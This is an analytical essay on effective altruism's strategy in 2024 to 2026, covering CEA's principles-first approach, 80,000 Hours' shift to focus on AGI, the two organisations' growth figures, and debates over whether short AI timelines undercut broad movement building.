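When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) looked for a new chief executive after the FTX collapse, its board was open to a change of direction. Zach Robinson, who got the job, decided against turning CEA into an AI organisation. In August 2024, CEA committed itself to a "principles-first" approach, which puts EA's way of choosing between problems ahead of any one problem. He named four principles, which match those in the movement's online introduction: scope sensitivity (saving a thousand lives matters far more than saving ten), scout mindset (looking for the truth instead of defending your existing views), impartiality and recognition of trade-offs.

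Robinson argued that many people want to know how to do more good with their careers or donations, and that campaigns for a single cause may never reach them. He had been one of those people. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but without success. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he liked the idea of a career spent helping others as much as possible, and he worked there on global health and farm animals. At first he considered AI safety a delusion of privileged technologists. He changed his mind after many hours of talking to people who disagreed with him about causes but shared his values. They were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

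Claire Zabel had worried that EA's philosophy puts some people off. In Robinson's story, the direct pitch put someone off, but the story doesn't show which reaction is more common.

He also thought a mixed community would adapt better. AI safety advocates had asked animal campaigners how to win regulation and get companies to adopt voluntary standards, and he doubted the two groups would have met without EA. A community focused only on AI safety might be slow to take up related problems, such as how to govern the world after AGI arrives.

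Robinson wanted EA's organisations both to take this approach and to build separate fields, and he didn't claim that the first was much better. He accepted that a scandal in one part of a large, connected community can harm the rest, so one person's misconduct in AI safety could damage campaigners for animals. He also accepted that some causes might be much more important than others, in which case people would do better to build expertise in those.

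In practice, CEA's principles-first programmes gave some causes more attention than others. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the sessions on the largest stages were about EA in general. Of the rest, 64 per cent covered existential risk (about 43 per cent of all sessions on those stages), 21 per cent global health and 15 per cent animal welfare. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he sometimes worried that the emphasis could go too far.

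Money was one reason for the imbalance. Most of CEA's funding came from the Open Philanthropy team that worked on catastrophic risks, and Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. CEA could therefore hardly become more neutral between causes without finding other donors. Robinson also described how the movement's leaders could end up confirming their own priorities. If leaders favour existential risk in a survey, CEA may use the result to justify inviting more specialists in existential risk to the next meeting, and the leaders surveyed next will then favour it too.

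### Growth returns as a goal

CEA had set growth aside in 2024 while it rebuilt itself. It started the year with 34 staff, made more than 20 hires and still cut spending by $5.9 million, or 24 per cent, partly by running cheaper conferences. It also began to separate from Effective Ventures, the parent charity it had shared with 80,000 Hours.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then published a strategy for 2025 and 2026 that describes its new role as "stewardship". In the years before Robinson arrived, CEA had mainly provided services such as conferences and an online forum. It would now also take responsibility for work that helps the whole movement but is nobody's particular job, such as improving EA's reputation, finding new donors and setting common goals. Robinson distinguished stewardship from ownership, since other people could still lead or run competing events. CEA would sometimes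 accept friction with members because it existed to help the world, not the community.

The simplest reason for growth was that new members would do good through their careers and donations. Robinson also wanted to show funders and potential members that EA had recovered from FTX. The second reason is weaker, because rising membership can reassure people regardless of what the new members do.

CEA had some evidence that growth was possible. Participation in many of its programmes had fallen only modestly, even though CEA had spent less and hadn't been trying to grow. Its unfinished count suggested that the movement was still larger in 2025 than in 2021, before the boom that FTX funded.

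The strategy partly reversed the caution about publicity that CEA had adopted by 2017. Robinson thought that CEA had spent too little on telling its own stories and had let critics define the movement, much as Arepo had complained in 2022. But he worried that fast growth could attract bad actors, weaken the movement's standards of reasoning or give newcomers a bad experience, and he preferred steady growth to another boom and collapse.

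He was also trying to make the movement less dependent on one funder. One early project was to invite people at conferences to take the Giving What We Can pledge. In 2024, 203 people signed a full or trial pledge at these events, and Giving What We Can estimated that they would donate $9.8 million over their lifetimes. A year later, CEA used a stricter measure that counted only donations the pledge had caused, valuing a full pledge at $15,000 and a trial pledge at $1,500. By that measure, the 2024 pledges were worth about $1.5 million.

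In July 2025, CEA merged with EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants in several causes. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Most of the other funds did not yet have full-time leaders.

### What 80,000 Hours stopped doing

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours' chief executive announced its change of direction in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). Bowerman called it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, which most of the staff would not have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were still forming, so people who moved into the field soon could have more influence over them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

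80,000 Hours had put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016, so the new strategy changed how the staff spent their time more than what they believed. They would do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI and expected to publish no new articles about them for the foreseeable future. They would also do less to build the EA community.

Older articles and podcasts would stay online, though perhaps displayed less prominently. The job board would still list work in global health and animal welfare, but with a higher bar, and it might miss less established organisations. The change was smaller for the career advisers, who already prioritised people interested in AI, than for the podcast, which had covered many subjects.

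The staff would judge new projects by how much they helped AI go well, so a project could qualify without being mainly about AI. Advice on preventing pandemics could count, for example, if AI made it easier to create dangerous pathogens. The organisation also went ahead with its general career guide, in an edition that Penguin Random House scheduled for May 2026. It added two chapters on AI but kept its focus on finding a fulfilling career that does good.

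In its announcement, 80,000 Hours maintained that it was still cause-impartial, because it had chosen AI by asking how it could do the most good. 80,000 Hours (2026) repeated this claim in its May 2026 strategy, describing itself as "cause-neutral" and promising to change its work if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

Even a choice made impartially can become wrong, and an organisation is less likely to notice if it no longer studies the alternatives. A critic accused 80,000 Hours of treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours answered that people and organisations have always needed some intermediate goal to aim at. This is a good defence of specialising, but it does not address who will keep comparing AI with other problems. 80,000 Hours may have to rely on the broad community that CEA supports for that comparison.

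### Whether it could have kept both

The main objection to the shift came from people who largely accepted the need for more work on AI. One reader of the announcement was excited by the new plan, but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under a separate name and keep at least a small version of the original service. The organisation had spent thirteen years earning trust, improving its advice and rising in search results, and newer groups couldn't quickly match that. The reader also thought the old service was useful to people worried about AI, because if AGI was five years away, the world needed specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, including those who doubted the forecast.

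The movement appears to have relied heavily on 80,000 Hours. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents said it had been important in getting them involved, more than said the same of anything else. Its newsletter had about 560,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, while CEA's EA newsletter had about 64,000 in early 2026.

One young community builder said 80,000 Hours' broad list of pressing problems had led them to choose biosecurity when they had been heading for clinical medicine. They thought that if they had been new to EA in 2025, they would have felt pushed towards AI before they were ready and would probably have given up.

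A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied that the organisation had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but that a new brand wouldn't have settled what to do with the people and the website it already had. The staff wanted to be honest about how urgent they believed AI to be, and thought the site failed to convey this. The career guide would still teach readers to compare causes for themselves. The reply acknowledged that the shift could put off part of the traditional audience, which might reduce the organisation's impact on AI, but said that staying broad would mean missing people who cared about AI and had no interest in EA.

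Later that year, 80,000 Hours did build a new AI brand, the YouTube channel AI in Context. It launched in July 2025 and soon had over 150,000 subscribers, more than three times as many as the organisation's main channel. This supports the objectors on one point, since work on AI evidently didn't need the old name to find an audience. But keeping the original service up to date would still have taken researchers away from AI, unless a donor had paid for extra staff and 80,000 Hours had managed to hire them.

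The community builder also complained that nobody outside the organisation had been warned. Notice could have given other career advisers time to expand, and university groups time to replace reading lists that depended on 80,000 Hours' articles. Another reader doubted that earlier notice would have done much more than soften the shock. A third welcomed the announcement because EA's institutions had been favouring AI for years and newcomers could now see that plainly. Several of the movement's leaders had expressed a similar concern about honest labelling in 2023.

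### A condition for changing back

Another reader suggested that 80,000 Hours reassure people working on other causes by publicly promising to return to a broader focus if annual investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader left the exact figures open. The promise was meant to keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent.

80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong, such as new information about the course of AI or its own effectiveness, and that it would need fairly strong reasons to change direction. Its 2026 strategy names no figure or date that would trigger a change.

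80,000 Hours soon pushed back its AGI forecast slightly but kept its strategy unchanged. Until January 2026, the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on its website referred to AGI "by 2030". The wording then changed to "within the next decade". In a footnote, the organisation explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability of more than half.

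If advanced AI arrives a few years later than expected, the case for concentrating on it could still hold, and new recruits could have more time to be useful. But a plan justified by an early date should become less attractive as that date moves back, and outsiders can't tell how much delay 80,000 Hours would accept. The organisation could make this clear by setting a fixed trigger for changing course, though a financial panic could set it off while research continued to advance. To avoid that problem, it could promise to publish a new comparison of causes when the trigger was met, rather than to change course automatically.

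### What the organisations counted

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) aimed to increase the number of people who engaged with its programmes in certain ways by 7.5 to 10 per cent in 2025, and reported growth of 20 to 25 per cent. In its progress report, CEA said that it spent only 0.4 per cent more on comparable activities. CEA sorts these people into four groups, and each group in the table includes everyone in the rows below it.

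| What puts someone in the group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring: for example, viewing three pages of the main EA website or clicking a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Engaging repeatedly: for example, finishing an online course or attending a regional conference | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act on EA's principles: mostly measured by attendance at EA Global, CEA's selective main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
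| Contributing: taking a recognisably high-impact job after using a CEA programme | 2,250 | 2,700 |

About 9,200 more people viewed at least three pages of the website in 2025 than in 2024, which could account for most of the largest group's growth of 11,000 people. Someone can read three pages and never think about EA again, so more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more impact.

The movement's leaders valued that kind of contact very little. Before the shift, Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for heads of EA's community-building organisations. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports that respondents considered one highly engaged member about as valuable as 10,000 people who had read something like a long article on EA, leaving aside any who later became highly engaged. At that rate, the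 11,000 extra explorers were worth roughly one committed member. The 1,000 extra people in the third group matter much more if most of them are as committed as CEA assumes.

Counting the last group comes closest to measuring impact, but CEA lost access to the necessary data in November 2025 and estimated the rest of the year from the earlier trend. It didn't directly try to increase this group in 2025, and some of these people would have taken the same jobs without CEA. The count also leaves out people whose main contribution is donating. When a reader asked whether CEA had considered measuring career changes and extra funding instead, a new staff member replied that this was a priority.

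The growth also followed two years of moderate decline. If a programme had shrunk by 10 per cent in each of those years, growing by 25 per cent would have returned it to about its original size. CEA has therefore shown that it could reverse a decline, but not yet that it can make EA much larger than before. Some parts of the community didn't grow at all. For example, about 1,800 people read at least 20 posts and wrote something on the EA Forum in each year.

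CEA set a lower growth target of 10 to 15 per cent for 2026 because it wanted time to improve its programmes. It plans much faster growth from 2027, especially among people who are already committed.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted about 579,000 hours of reading, listening and watching in 2024, up 30 per cent from 2022. By September 2025, when it published the review, the total for that year was already more than twice the 2024 figure, mostly because of video. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had drawn 5.1 million views. If viewers watched for ten minutes on average, the film produced 850,000 hours, more than the organisation's total for 2024.

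The organisation's experience with advertising is a reason to be careful with such totals. It spent $4.8 million on paid marketing over two and a half years and drew large audiences, but then found the adverts weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Popular videos may do better, since people choose to watch them, but 80,000 Hours had not yet decided how to judge the video programme. It also warned that its review would have been less positive if staff had spent longer on it, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly.

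Its figures on jobs are more useful to a funder. Since restarting its headhunting service in 2023, the organisation had carried out 491 searches for employers and knew of 24 hires to which they had made some difference. The job board placed more people. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 describes a survey of 91 employers that identified about 181 new placements. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, about a fifth of the best candidates had come through the board, but so had a growing number of weak ones.

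The placements don't show whether the shift worked, because the job board was already successful and nobody knows how many of these people would have found the same jobs anyway. Visits to the website fell in 2025, but 80,000 Hours attributed this mainly to the marketing cuts, so the fall is weak evidence of how readers reacted to the focus on AI. As of early September 2026, the latest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025, and no results had been published for the strategy's second year.

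### How leaders and members would divide the effort

Most leaders of EA's community-building organisations wanted some work for the whole movement and some for particular causes. Before their 2023 meeting, 41 of them rated statements in a survey from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On average, they leaned slightly towards putting more effort into particular fields than into EA (4.7) and were against replacing all the general EA conferences with conferences on particular causes (3.1). They agreed more clearly that AI safety work should include many more people from outside EA (5.7) and that leading universities should have separate groups for EA and AI safety (5.4).

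By 2024, respondents' agreement that the movement should promote AI safety more than other EA ideas had dropped by over a point on the same scale, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed. Moss and Sleegers caution that the change may reflect who was invited, because the 2024 meeting focused on EA's reputation and funding. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some thought they would have answered differently with more time.

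The leaders also suggested how the community should divide its money over the next five years. On average, they wanted 26.8 per cent to go to AI, 15.7 per cent to global health, 14.7 per cent to farm animals and 10.2 per cent to building EA and related communities. The last figure combines EA groups with groups for a single cause, so it can't settle the disagreement between CEA and 80,000 Hours. Although the 25 leaders mostly run similar organisations, their individual answers for AI varied widely, from about 5 to 45 per cent.

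The same leaders wanted far more people to hear about EA. Ideally, they thought, its core websites would receive 19 million visitors in the next year, about as many as in their entire history. This was an ideal rather than a target, and professional community builders might be expected to favour larger communities. Still, CEA could reasonably claim support for trying to grow.

The surveys of ordinary members asked them to rate causes, including building the EA movement. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* found that members' level of involvement predicted their priorities better than anything else. Highly engaged members gave higher ratings to AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement, while less engaged members cared more about climate change and global health.

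The most involved members therefore seem to value both AI safety and a broad movement, although 80,000 Hours and CEA had to choose which to work on. The survey can't show why more involved members are more concerned about AI. Members may become convinced as they learn more, or people who remain unconvinced may leave. If unconvinced people tend to leave, many of the beginners CEA attracts won't stay unless they find a place in EA for the causes they came with.

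### Who took on the broader work

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, it suggested existing organisations for people who wanted advice on other causes, such as Probably Good, which covers many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals. It also saw room for a new organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity and nuclear security that were unconnected with AI.

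These groups can give much of the same advice, but they don't have the same audience. In 2024, 80,000 Hours spent $10.4 million, advised about 1,300 people individually and had 6.6 million website visits. Someone who doesn't yet know which problem to work on is unlikely to search for an animal careers service. Probably Good is the closest substitute for that person, if they hear of it.

CEA took on some of the practical work itself. In 2025 it launched a four-day online course for people who wanted to move into a high-impact career. It also took over a list of openings, the EA Opportunities Board, which it thought would otherwise have disappeared. The number of visitors who clicked on at least three openings there rose from 504 to 1,273 in a year. CEA didn't advertise the board widely because it wasn't confident it was ready. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' job board recorded about 960,000 clicks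 on vacancies in 2024.

The School for Moral Ambition, which the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman co-founded, addresses a wider public. It encourages people with successful careers to work on large social problems instead, without asking them to join EA. It began before 80,000 Hours changed course, so it wasn't a response to the gap. When members of the movement debated whether EA had stalled, one cited the School's launch as one sign that it hadn't. For anyone who mainly wants EA's ideas to spread, a popular organisation with a different name may be a success. CEA's figures wouldn't reflect that success, because they cover only people who use CEA's own programmes.

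## Whether short AI timelines defeat the case for a broad movement, 2025–2026

Short AI timelines are estimates that AGI or similarly transformative AI will arrive within a few years. The main argument against movement building on such timelines is that a student who joins today may need several years of study and junior jobs before doing anything useful. If AGI arrives first, the recruiter would have done better to spend the time on AI safety directly.

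### When recruitment pays off

Suppose someone can spend the next year either on AI safety or on outreach. A year of outreach yields three years of useful work by other people, starting four years later. If q is the chance that such work will still matter by then, outreach is the better choice when

3 × q > 1

so q has to exceed one third. If outreach yields ten years of work, q only has to exceed one tenth.

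Forecasters disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that AI would match top experts at nearly all mental tasks by 2030, with an 80 per cent interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, expected the full automation of remote work around 2045. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord still held that view in August but couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25 per cent by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031. At the short end, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that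 AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

These forecasts concern different milestones, but each gives a rough value for q. The table assumes that recruits start work around the end of 2030 and that their work stops mattering once the milestone arrives. The table counts Amodei's "almost certainly" as at least 90 per cent.

| Forecaster | Chance that recruits are in time | Value of a year of outreach (a year of direct work = 1) |
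|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10% at most | 0.3 at most |
| Kokotajlo, Greenblatt | about 50% | 1.5 |
| Ord | about 80% | 2.4 |

Direct work is clearly better only on Amodei's forecast. Outreach is still worth more on the forecast of Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, but its advantage shrinks if recruits take longer to become useful. Kokotajlo gave a 37 per cent chance that transformative AI would not arrive before January 2033, so outreach whose recruits start work then is worth only 1.1 times as much as direct work.

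Ord applied the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thought needed about five years to have much effect. He saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would come sooner, which leaves the book with 80 per cent of its value. He guessed that if someone's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He counted movement building and training students among these projects.

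### What the simple sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that the yield of outreach is known, although early estimates of it proved far too high. If half the recruits would have entered the field anyway, a year of outreach would add only a year and a half of work, and q would have to exceed two thirds for outreach to be the better choice. It would exceed that on Ord's forecast but not on Kokotajlo's.

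It also assumes that a year of work is equally valuable now and later. If work now is twice as valuable, q again has to exceed two thirds. If it is three times as valuable, outreach can't be the better choice even if AGI is certain to be far off.

A writer who posts as tlevin tried to improve on both this assumption and the idea of a single deadline. The decisions that determine how AI turns out will probably come both before and after any milestone. When asked how the importance of these decisions was spread over time, Greenblatt endorsed rough shares for four periods. tlevin then gave extra weight to the early period, when few people are working on the problem and it is easier to see which companies and politicians matter.

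| When the decisions come | Share of importance | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

tlevin used these figures to assess a two-year master's degree, but they apply to recruitment too. People who become useful in 2033 are in time for 60 per cent of the important decisions, so outreach that yields three years of their work is worth 1.8. After weighting, they are in time for only 32 per cent, and outreach is worth slightly less than direct work. People who become useful in 2031 are in time for about 44 per cent, which gives 1.3. The answer therefore depends on a difference of two years in how fast recruits learn, and on weights that tlevin adapted from a survey about a slightly different question and said might be completely wrong.

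MacAskill and Mia Taylor disputed the idea that effort matters most when timelines are short in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They accepted that outreach to students is worth much less if AI research is automated by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045. But they pointed out that a movement has time to grow when timelines are longer. They put EA's past growth at 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. By then, though, governments and other funders would probably also be working on AI risk, leaving less for the movement to do.

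They also asked how much good it does to prevent an AI takeover, which depends on how well people would then use the future. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the version on the EA Forum, gives their separate estimates. Taylor thought the future would be worth 29 per cent more if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, and MacAskill thought 54 per cent more. On these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier case. They thought experienced researchers who could start immediately might well achieve that larger cut in the earlier case, while funders should plan for something closer to 2035. Their estimates of the future's value in the 2027 case differ almost fivefold, so the percentages are best read as organised guesses.

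AI safety groups and EA groups both recruit students who need years to become useful, so short timelines count against both kinds of recruitment. They count against the broader EA approach in particular only if its wider curriculum slows people down without making them better at AI safety work.

### People who can change their plans

Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, argued in September 2025 that EA makes people better at AI safety work. Her organisation had moved its focus to AI six months earlier, and she wanted her team to keep teaching EA's ideas and encouraging readers to join the movement. Speaking for herself, she based her argument on what would help AI go well, setting aside the benefit of having people who could move to another cause.

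Her first reason was that nobody knows which projects will help. She compared the effort to a start-up still testing products rather than a factory that only needs more staff. Concerns such as the use of AI to seize power had become prominent only recently, and faster progress would force people to revise their plans more often, with less guidance from institutions. Someone who had learned only the current research agenda might be slow to notice that it had become obsolete.

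Koehler also thought the work needed people who reason explicitly about right and wrong, because common sense offers little help with whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. The money and power in the field also tempt people to do what benefits them, and a moral community can reward them for resisting. She acknowledged that people often behave well without moral theory, but said they do so in familiar situations, where earlier generations have already done the reasoning.

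She considered other movements that might supply such people. She thought the rationalists were flexible and original but more interested in accurate reasoning than in doing good. The professional AI safety field had gained strength by concentrating on concrete work, which left less room for awkward moral questions. The School for Moral Ambition shared much of EA's outlook but didn't focus on AI. Starting a new movement would take time and probably fail.

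Her argument works only if EA either teaches these qualities or attracts people who already have them. One leader who read her memo thought that teaching the concepts achieved little, because it worked only on people who were already close to being effective altruists. On that view, EA is valuable because it finds such people and introduces them to one another. Koehler thought that EA's articles and courses often strengthened the tendency these people already had, too. If EA mainly selects people, it can work faster than a long education would, so short timelines are less of a problem. But in that case, some of these people would have started working on AI without EA.

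The evidence came mostly from people inside the movement. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy believed that, person for person, effective altruists still outperformed others in AI safety, for example in founding research agendas. Caleb Parikh went further and said that nearly all the "top-tier positive contributors" to shaping AGI shared EA-type values, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists. He listed more than a dozen well-known researchers.

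A commenter called titotal objected that the people with the most influence over AGI are those who build it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has publicly broken with EA. Parikh explained that he had meant people with a good influence. Another commenter replied that this made the claim nearly circular. If "top-tier" means institutes working on the dangers that EA considers most important, and EA encourages its members to join them, most of their staff will share its values. That definition would exclude researchers studying bias or the effects of AI on jobs. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would follow similar recruits from EA groups and AI safety groups and have judges rate their later work without knowing where they came from.

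Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubted that EA gives people the independence Koehler hoped for. She called EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic" and thought young members were afraid to disagree with the strategy of working alongside AI companies. Another critic thought friendships within a single community had made people less willing to oppose those companies.

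One commenter replied from experience that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the typical team handling misuse at a leading AI company, but over 80 per cent of the people on the least glamorous safety projects. These figures describe the makeup of particular teams, so they don't settle Elmore's complaint about where most recruits end up. A large company can employ many of the movement's recruits and still have few of them on any one team. If Elmore is right, EA's moral training is weakest where Koehler most wanted it to help, in resisting the pull of money and status.

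### MacAskill's third way

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), MacAskill proposed that EA work on the whole transition to a world with AGI while continuing its existing work. He offered this as an alternative to two attitudes he had met: that EA was a relic that could fade now that AI safety had its own institutions, and that it should return to poverty, animals and giving.

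That would add problems that AI safety usually leaves out. They include the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character that companies give them, their use for mass persuasion or coups, and the gradual loss of human control over society. MacAskill thought these problems together were at least as important as technical alignment and biological risk, and that hardly anyone was preparing to work on them. He suggested rough shares:

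- Teaching: perhaps 30 per cent or more of EA courses would cover problems outside AI safety, biological risk, animal welfare and global health.
- Public debate: about half of EA's online discussion would concern the transition to AGI.
- People: about 15 per cent of members would work mainly on the newer problems, rising to 30 per cent or more, and at least half would consider moving into them within a few years.

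He argued that short timelines support a broader curriculum for student groups. He assumed that a typical member is 20 years old and needs three years before contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 could start in 2028 at the earliest. Extra alignment researchers would be most valuable if AGI came very soon, when that student would still be at university. If it came later, the student would be ready, but the risk of takeover would probably be lower and other problems would matter comparatively more. Many of those problems would also remain whether or not people solved alignment. He admitted that the argument wasn't yet decisive and that an EA group might miss out on the boom in AI safety groups. He wanted universities to have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events.

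He also thought that improving the movement's culture would now do more good than adding people. A footnote offers a simple economic model,

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where V is the good the movement does, K its money, L its people's work, and A its culture, institutions and knowledge. MacAskill expected people to matter more than money, which makes α less than a half. If it is 0.3, 10 per cent more people raise V by about 7 per cent, while a 10 per cent improvement in A raises it by the full 10 per cent. If money and people both double, the same improvement in A does twice as much good as before. He expected both to grow quickly, partly because of wealth from AI companies.

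The model gives a reason why culture matters more in a richer movement, but it can't be used to show that improving culture takes fewer resources than recruiting members. Nobody has a measure of A. MacAskill thought organisations neglected culture partly because it is hard to measure, whereas they can count recruits and report the total. He expected cultural change to be quicker than recruitment, which typically takes years, because existing members could move to different work. One of his ideas was to press experienced members to write and speak more about EA. Michelle Hutchinson found such activity tiring and thought it better to create jobs for it than to pull people away from the jobs they had.

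Zabel, whose memo had encouraged recruiters to rely less on EA, agreed with MacAskill that the movement had since gone too far in that direction. She also thought many people who had gone quiet in EA still held its values and were applying them in AI work. Her agreement supports the direction of his plan but doesn't settle how much effort each new problem should get.

Other readers doubted that the new problems were ready for many people to work on them. One, posting as cb, thought fields such as AI welfare had so few mentors and so little feedback that newcomers could easily do harm by pushing the fields in a bad direction, and that anyone wise enough to avoid this might be just as useful in AI safety. cb also suspected that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. Raymond D, who worked on several of the problems, worried about who would join. He would probably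 choose not to double the number of people in these areas if the newcomers all leaned towards judging actions purely by their consequences.

Nick Laing objected that a movement can be doing well without producing new ideas. He pointed to record donations to GiveWell, progress against factory farming and new charities with budgets in the millions, and warned against moving people to other work just as they had become good at something. MacAskill replied that a movement can do a lot of good and still achieve much less than it could have if it chooses the wrong priorities. Both points are consistent with MacAskill's suggested shares, which would leave most people in their current work.

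Ord used a simple example to argue for a mixture. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90 per cent chance that people waste most of the future's value. The chance of a very good outcome is then only 1 per cent. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10 per cent, but halving both dangers would raise it to about 30 per cent. So someone who thinks takeover very likely can still have good reason to work on what comes after it.

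Robert M was not persuaded, because he expected superintelligent AI to take over decision-making from humans, whether that turned out well or badly. Preserving democracy would then matter mainly if it helped people build a friendly superintelligence.

Wei Dai raised a different problem with timing. He thought some of these questions, such as which systems are conscious, might take decades to answer, so only a long pause in AI development would allow enough time. A movement built to solve them sooner could create experts whose jobs depended on believing they had good solutions, and who would then resist a pause. MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but thought the first months of extra time would be the most valuable. In his view, extending the extra time from six months to a year might help at least as much as extending it from one decade to two, and would be far easier to achieve.

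Dai replied that this might not hold if several problems all need solutions. If people have a 50 per cent chance of solving one problem without a pause, 75 per cent after a ten-year pause and 87.5 per cent after twenty years, the second decade adds half as much as the first. If a good outcome requires solving four such problems, the chances are about 6, 32 and 59 per cent, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The disagreement affects what a broader movement should do if timelines are short. On MacAskill's view, research on these problems is worth starting even if little time remains, whereas Dai's view is that the same research could do harm unless the people doing it also make clear that they may need a long pause. A commenter on *Broad timelines* had seen almost no research on such problems that explained how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon.

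### Whether AI makes other causes pointless

Short timelines also raise doubts about a broad movement's work on poverty, animals and other risks. Researchers at Rethink Priorities examined three arguments that AI makes such work nearly useless. The arguments are that AI might solve these problems itself, kill everyone, or change the world so much that people should wait before acting.

The first argument works best for problems that mainly need inventions. AI could help design malaria drugs, and no industry would use AI to oppose that work. But someone still has to get new treatments to patients. Effective drugs for HIV already exist, yet political decisions in the United States removed much of the money and organisation that delivered them. The researchers cited an estimate that such cuts could cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

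Factory farming is harder for AI to solve, because meat companies can use AI too. An AI that follows what most people want might make factory farms cheaper to run instead of closing them. One reader thought AI could design an efficient way to produce cultured meat, and that factories could meet demand within a couple of years. The researchers accepted that building the factories might not be much of an obstacle, but doubted that people would buy the meat and that laws would allow it. If those doubts are right, campaigners who change attitudes or laws before AGI arrives could affect what AI does afterwards.

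Short AI timelines also favour projects with quick results, including many that EA has long supported. An insecticide-treated bednet, for example, lasts about three years. If there is a 30 per cent chance, spread evenly over those years, that AI either solves malaria or kills everyone, the net loses about 15 per cent of its expected value. A twenty-year plan to build clinics would lose much more.

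The possibility of extinction reduces the value of other work only in proportion to the risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, work on health and animals keeps most of its value in the other 90 per cent of cases. If the future is too uncertain to plan for, much AI safety work faces the same problem. The researchers noted that in 1951 Bertrand Russell expected nuclear weapons to lead to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government by the end of the century. Instead, older forms of diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter.

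These replies are convincing against the claim that other work is useless, but few supporters of AI safety need to make that claim. One commenter pointed out that even if other causes kept all their value, AI could still be much more important. The researchers had deliberately not made that comparison. Another commenter suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent. A project that looked twice as good as AI safety would be only 60 per cent as good after losing 70 per cent of its value. The researchers rejected a standard discount because AI can also make other work more valuable. For example, if AI gives more people the knowledge to make biological weapons, restricting the ingredients becomes more important.

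### Forgetting what the influence was for

A 2025 essay by a member of the movement warned that people moving from EA into AI safety might lose sight of their original aims. AI safety organisations were hiring from outside EA and working on less alarming questions to gain credibility, which they expected to use to help prevent extinction once they had the chance. The essayist thought most of these compromises were still reasonable, but compared them with those of an idealistic politician who keeps postponing the cause they entered politics to pursue.

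The essay describes a fictionalised retreat where few people were vegetarian and a talk on giving fell flat, so the scene shows only what the author feared. The author's complaint about BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, was more specific. One summary in its reading list covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before the risks the author considered most serious, and several people who had finished the course seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. This evidence comes from a few conversations, and the author doesn't say how many other students knew of this concern.

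A reader described three ways this could happen. People might keep gathering influence and never decide that it was time to use it. Their values might change a little with each compromise, or an organisation's might change with each new employee, until nobody wanted to turn back. Or people who had always sought approval might begin seeking it from politicians and executives who didn't reward concern about extinction. The reader guessed that the last was the most common.

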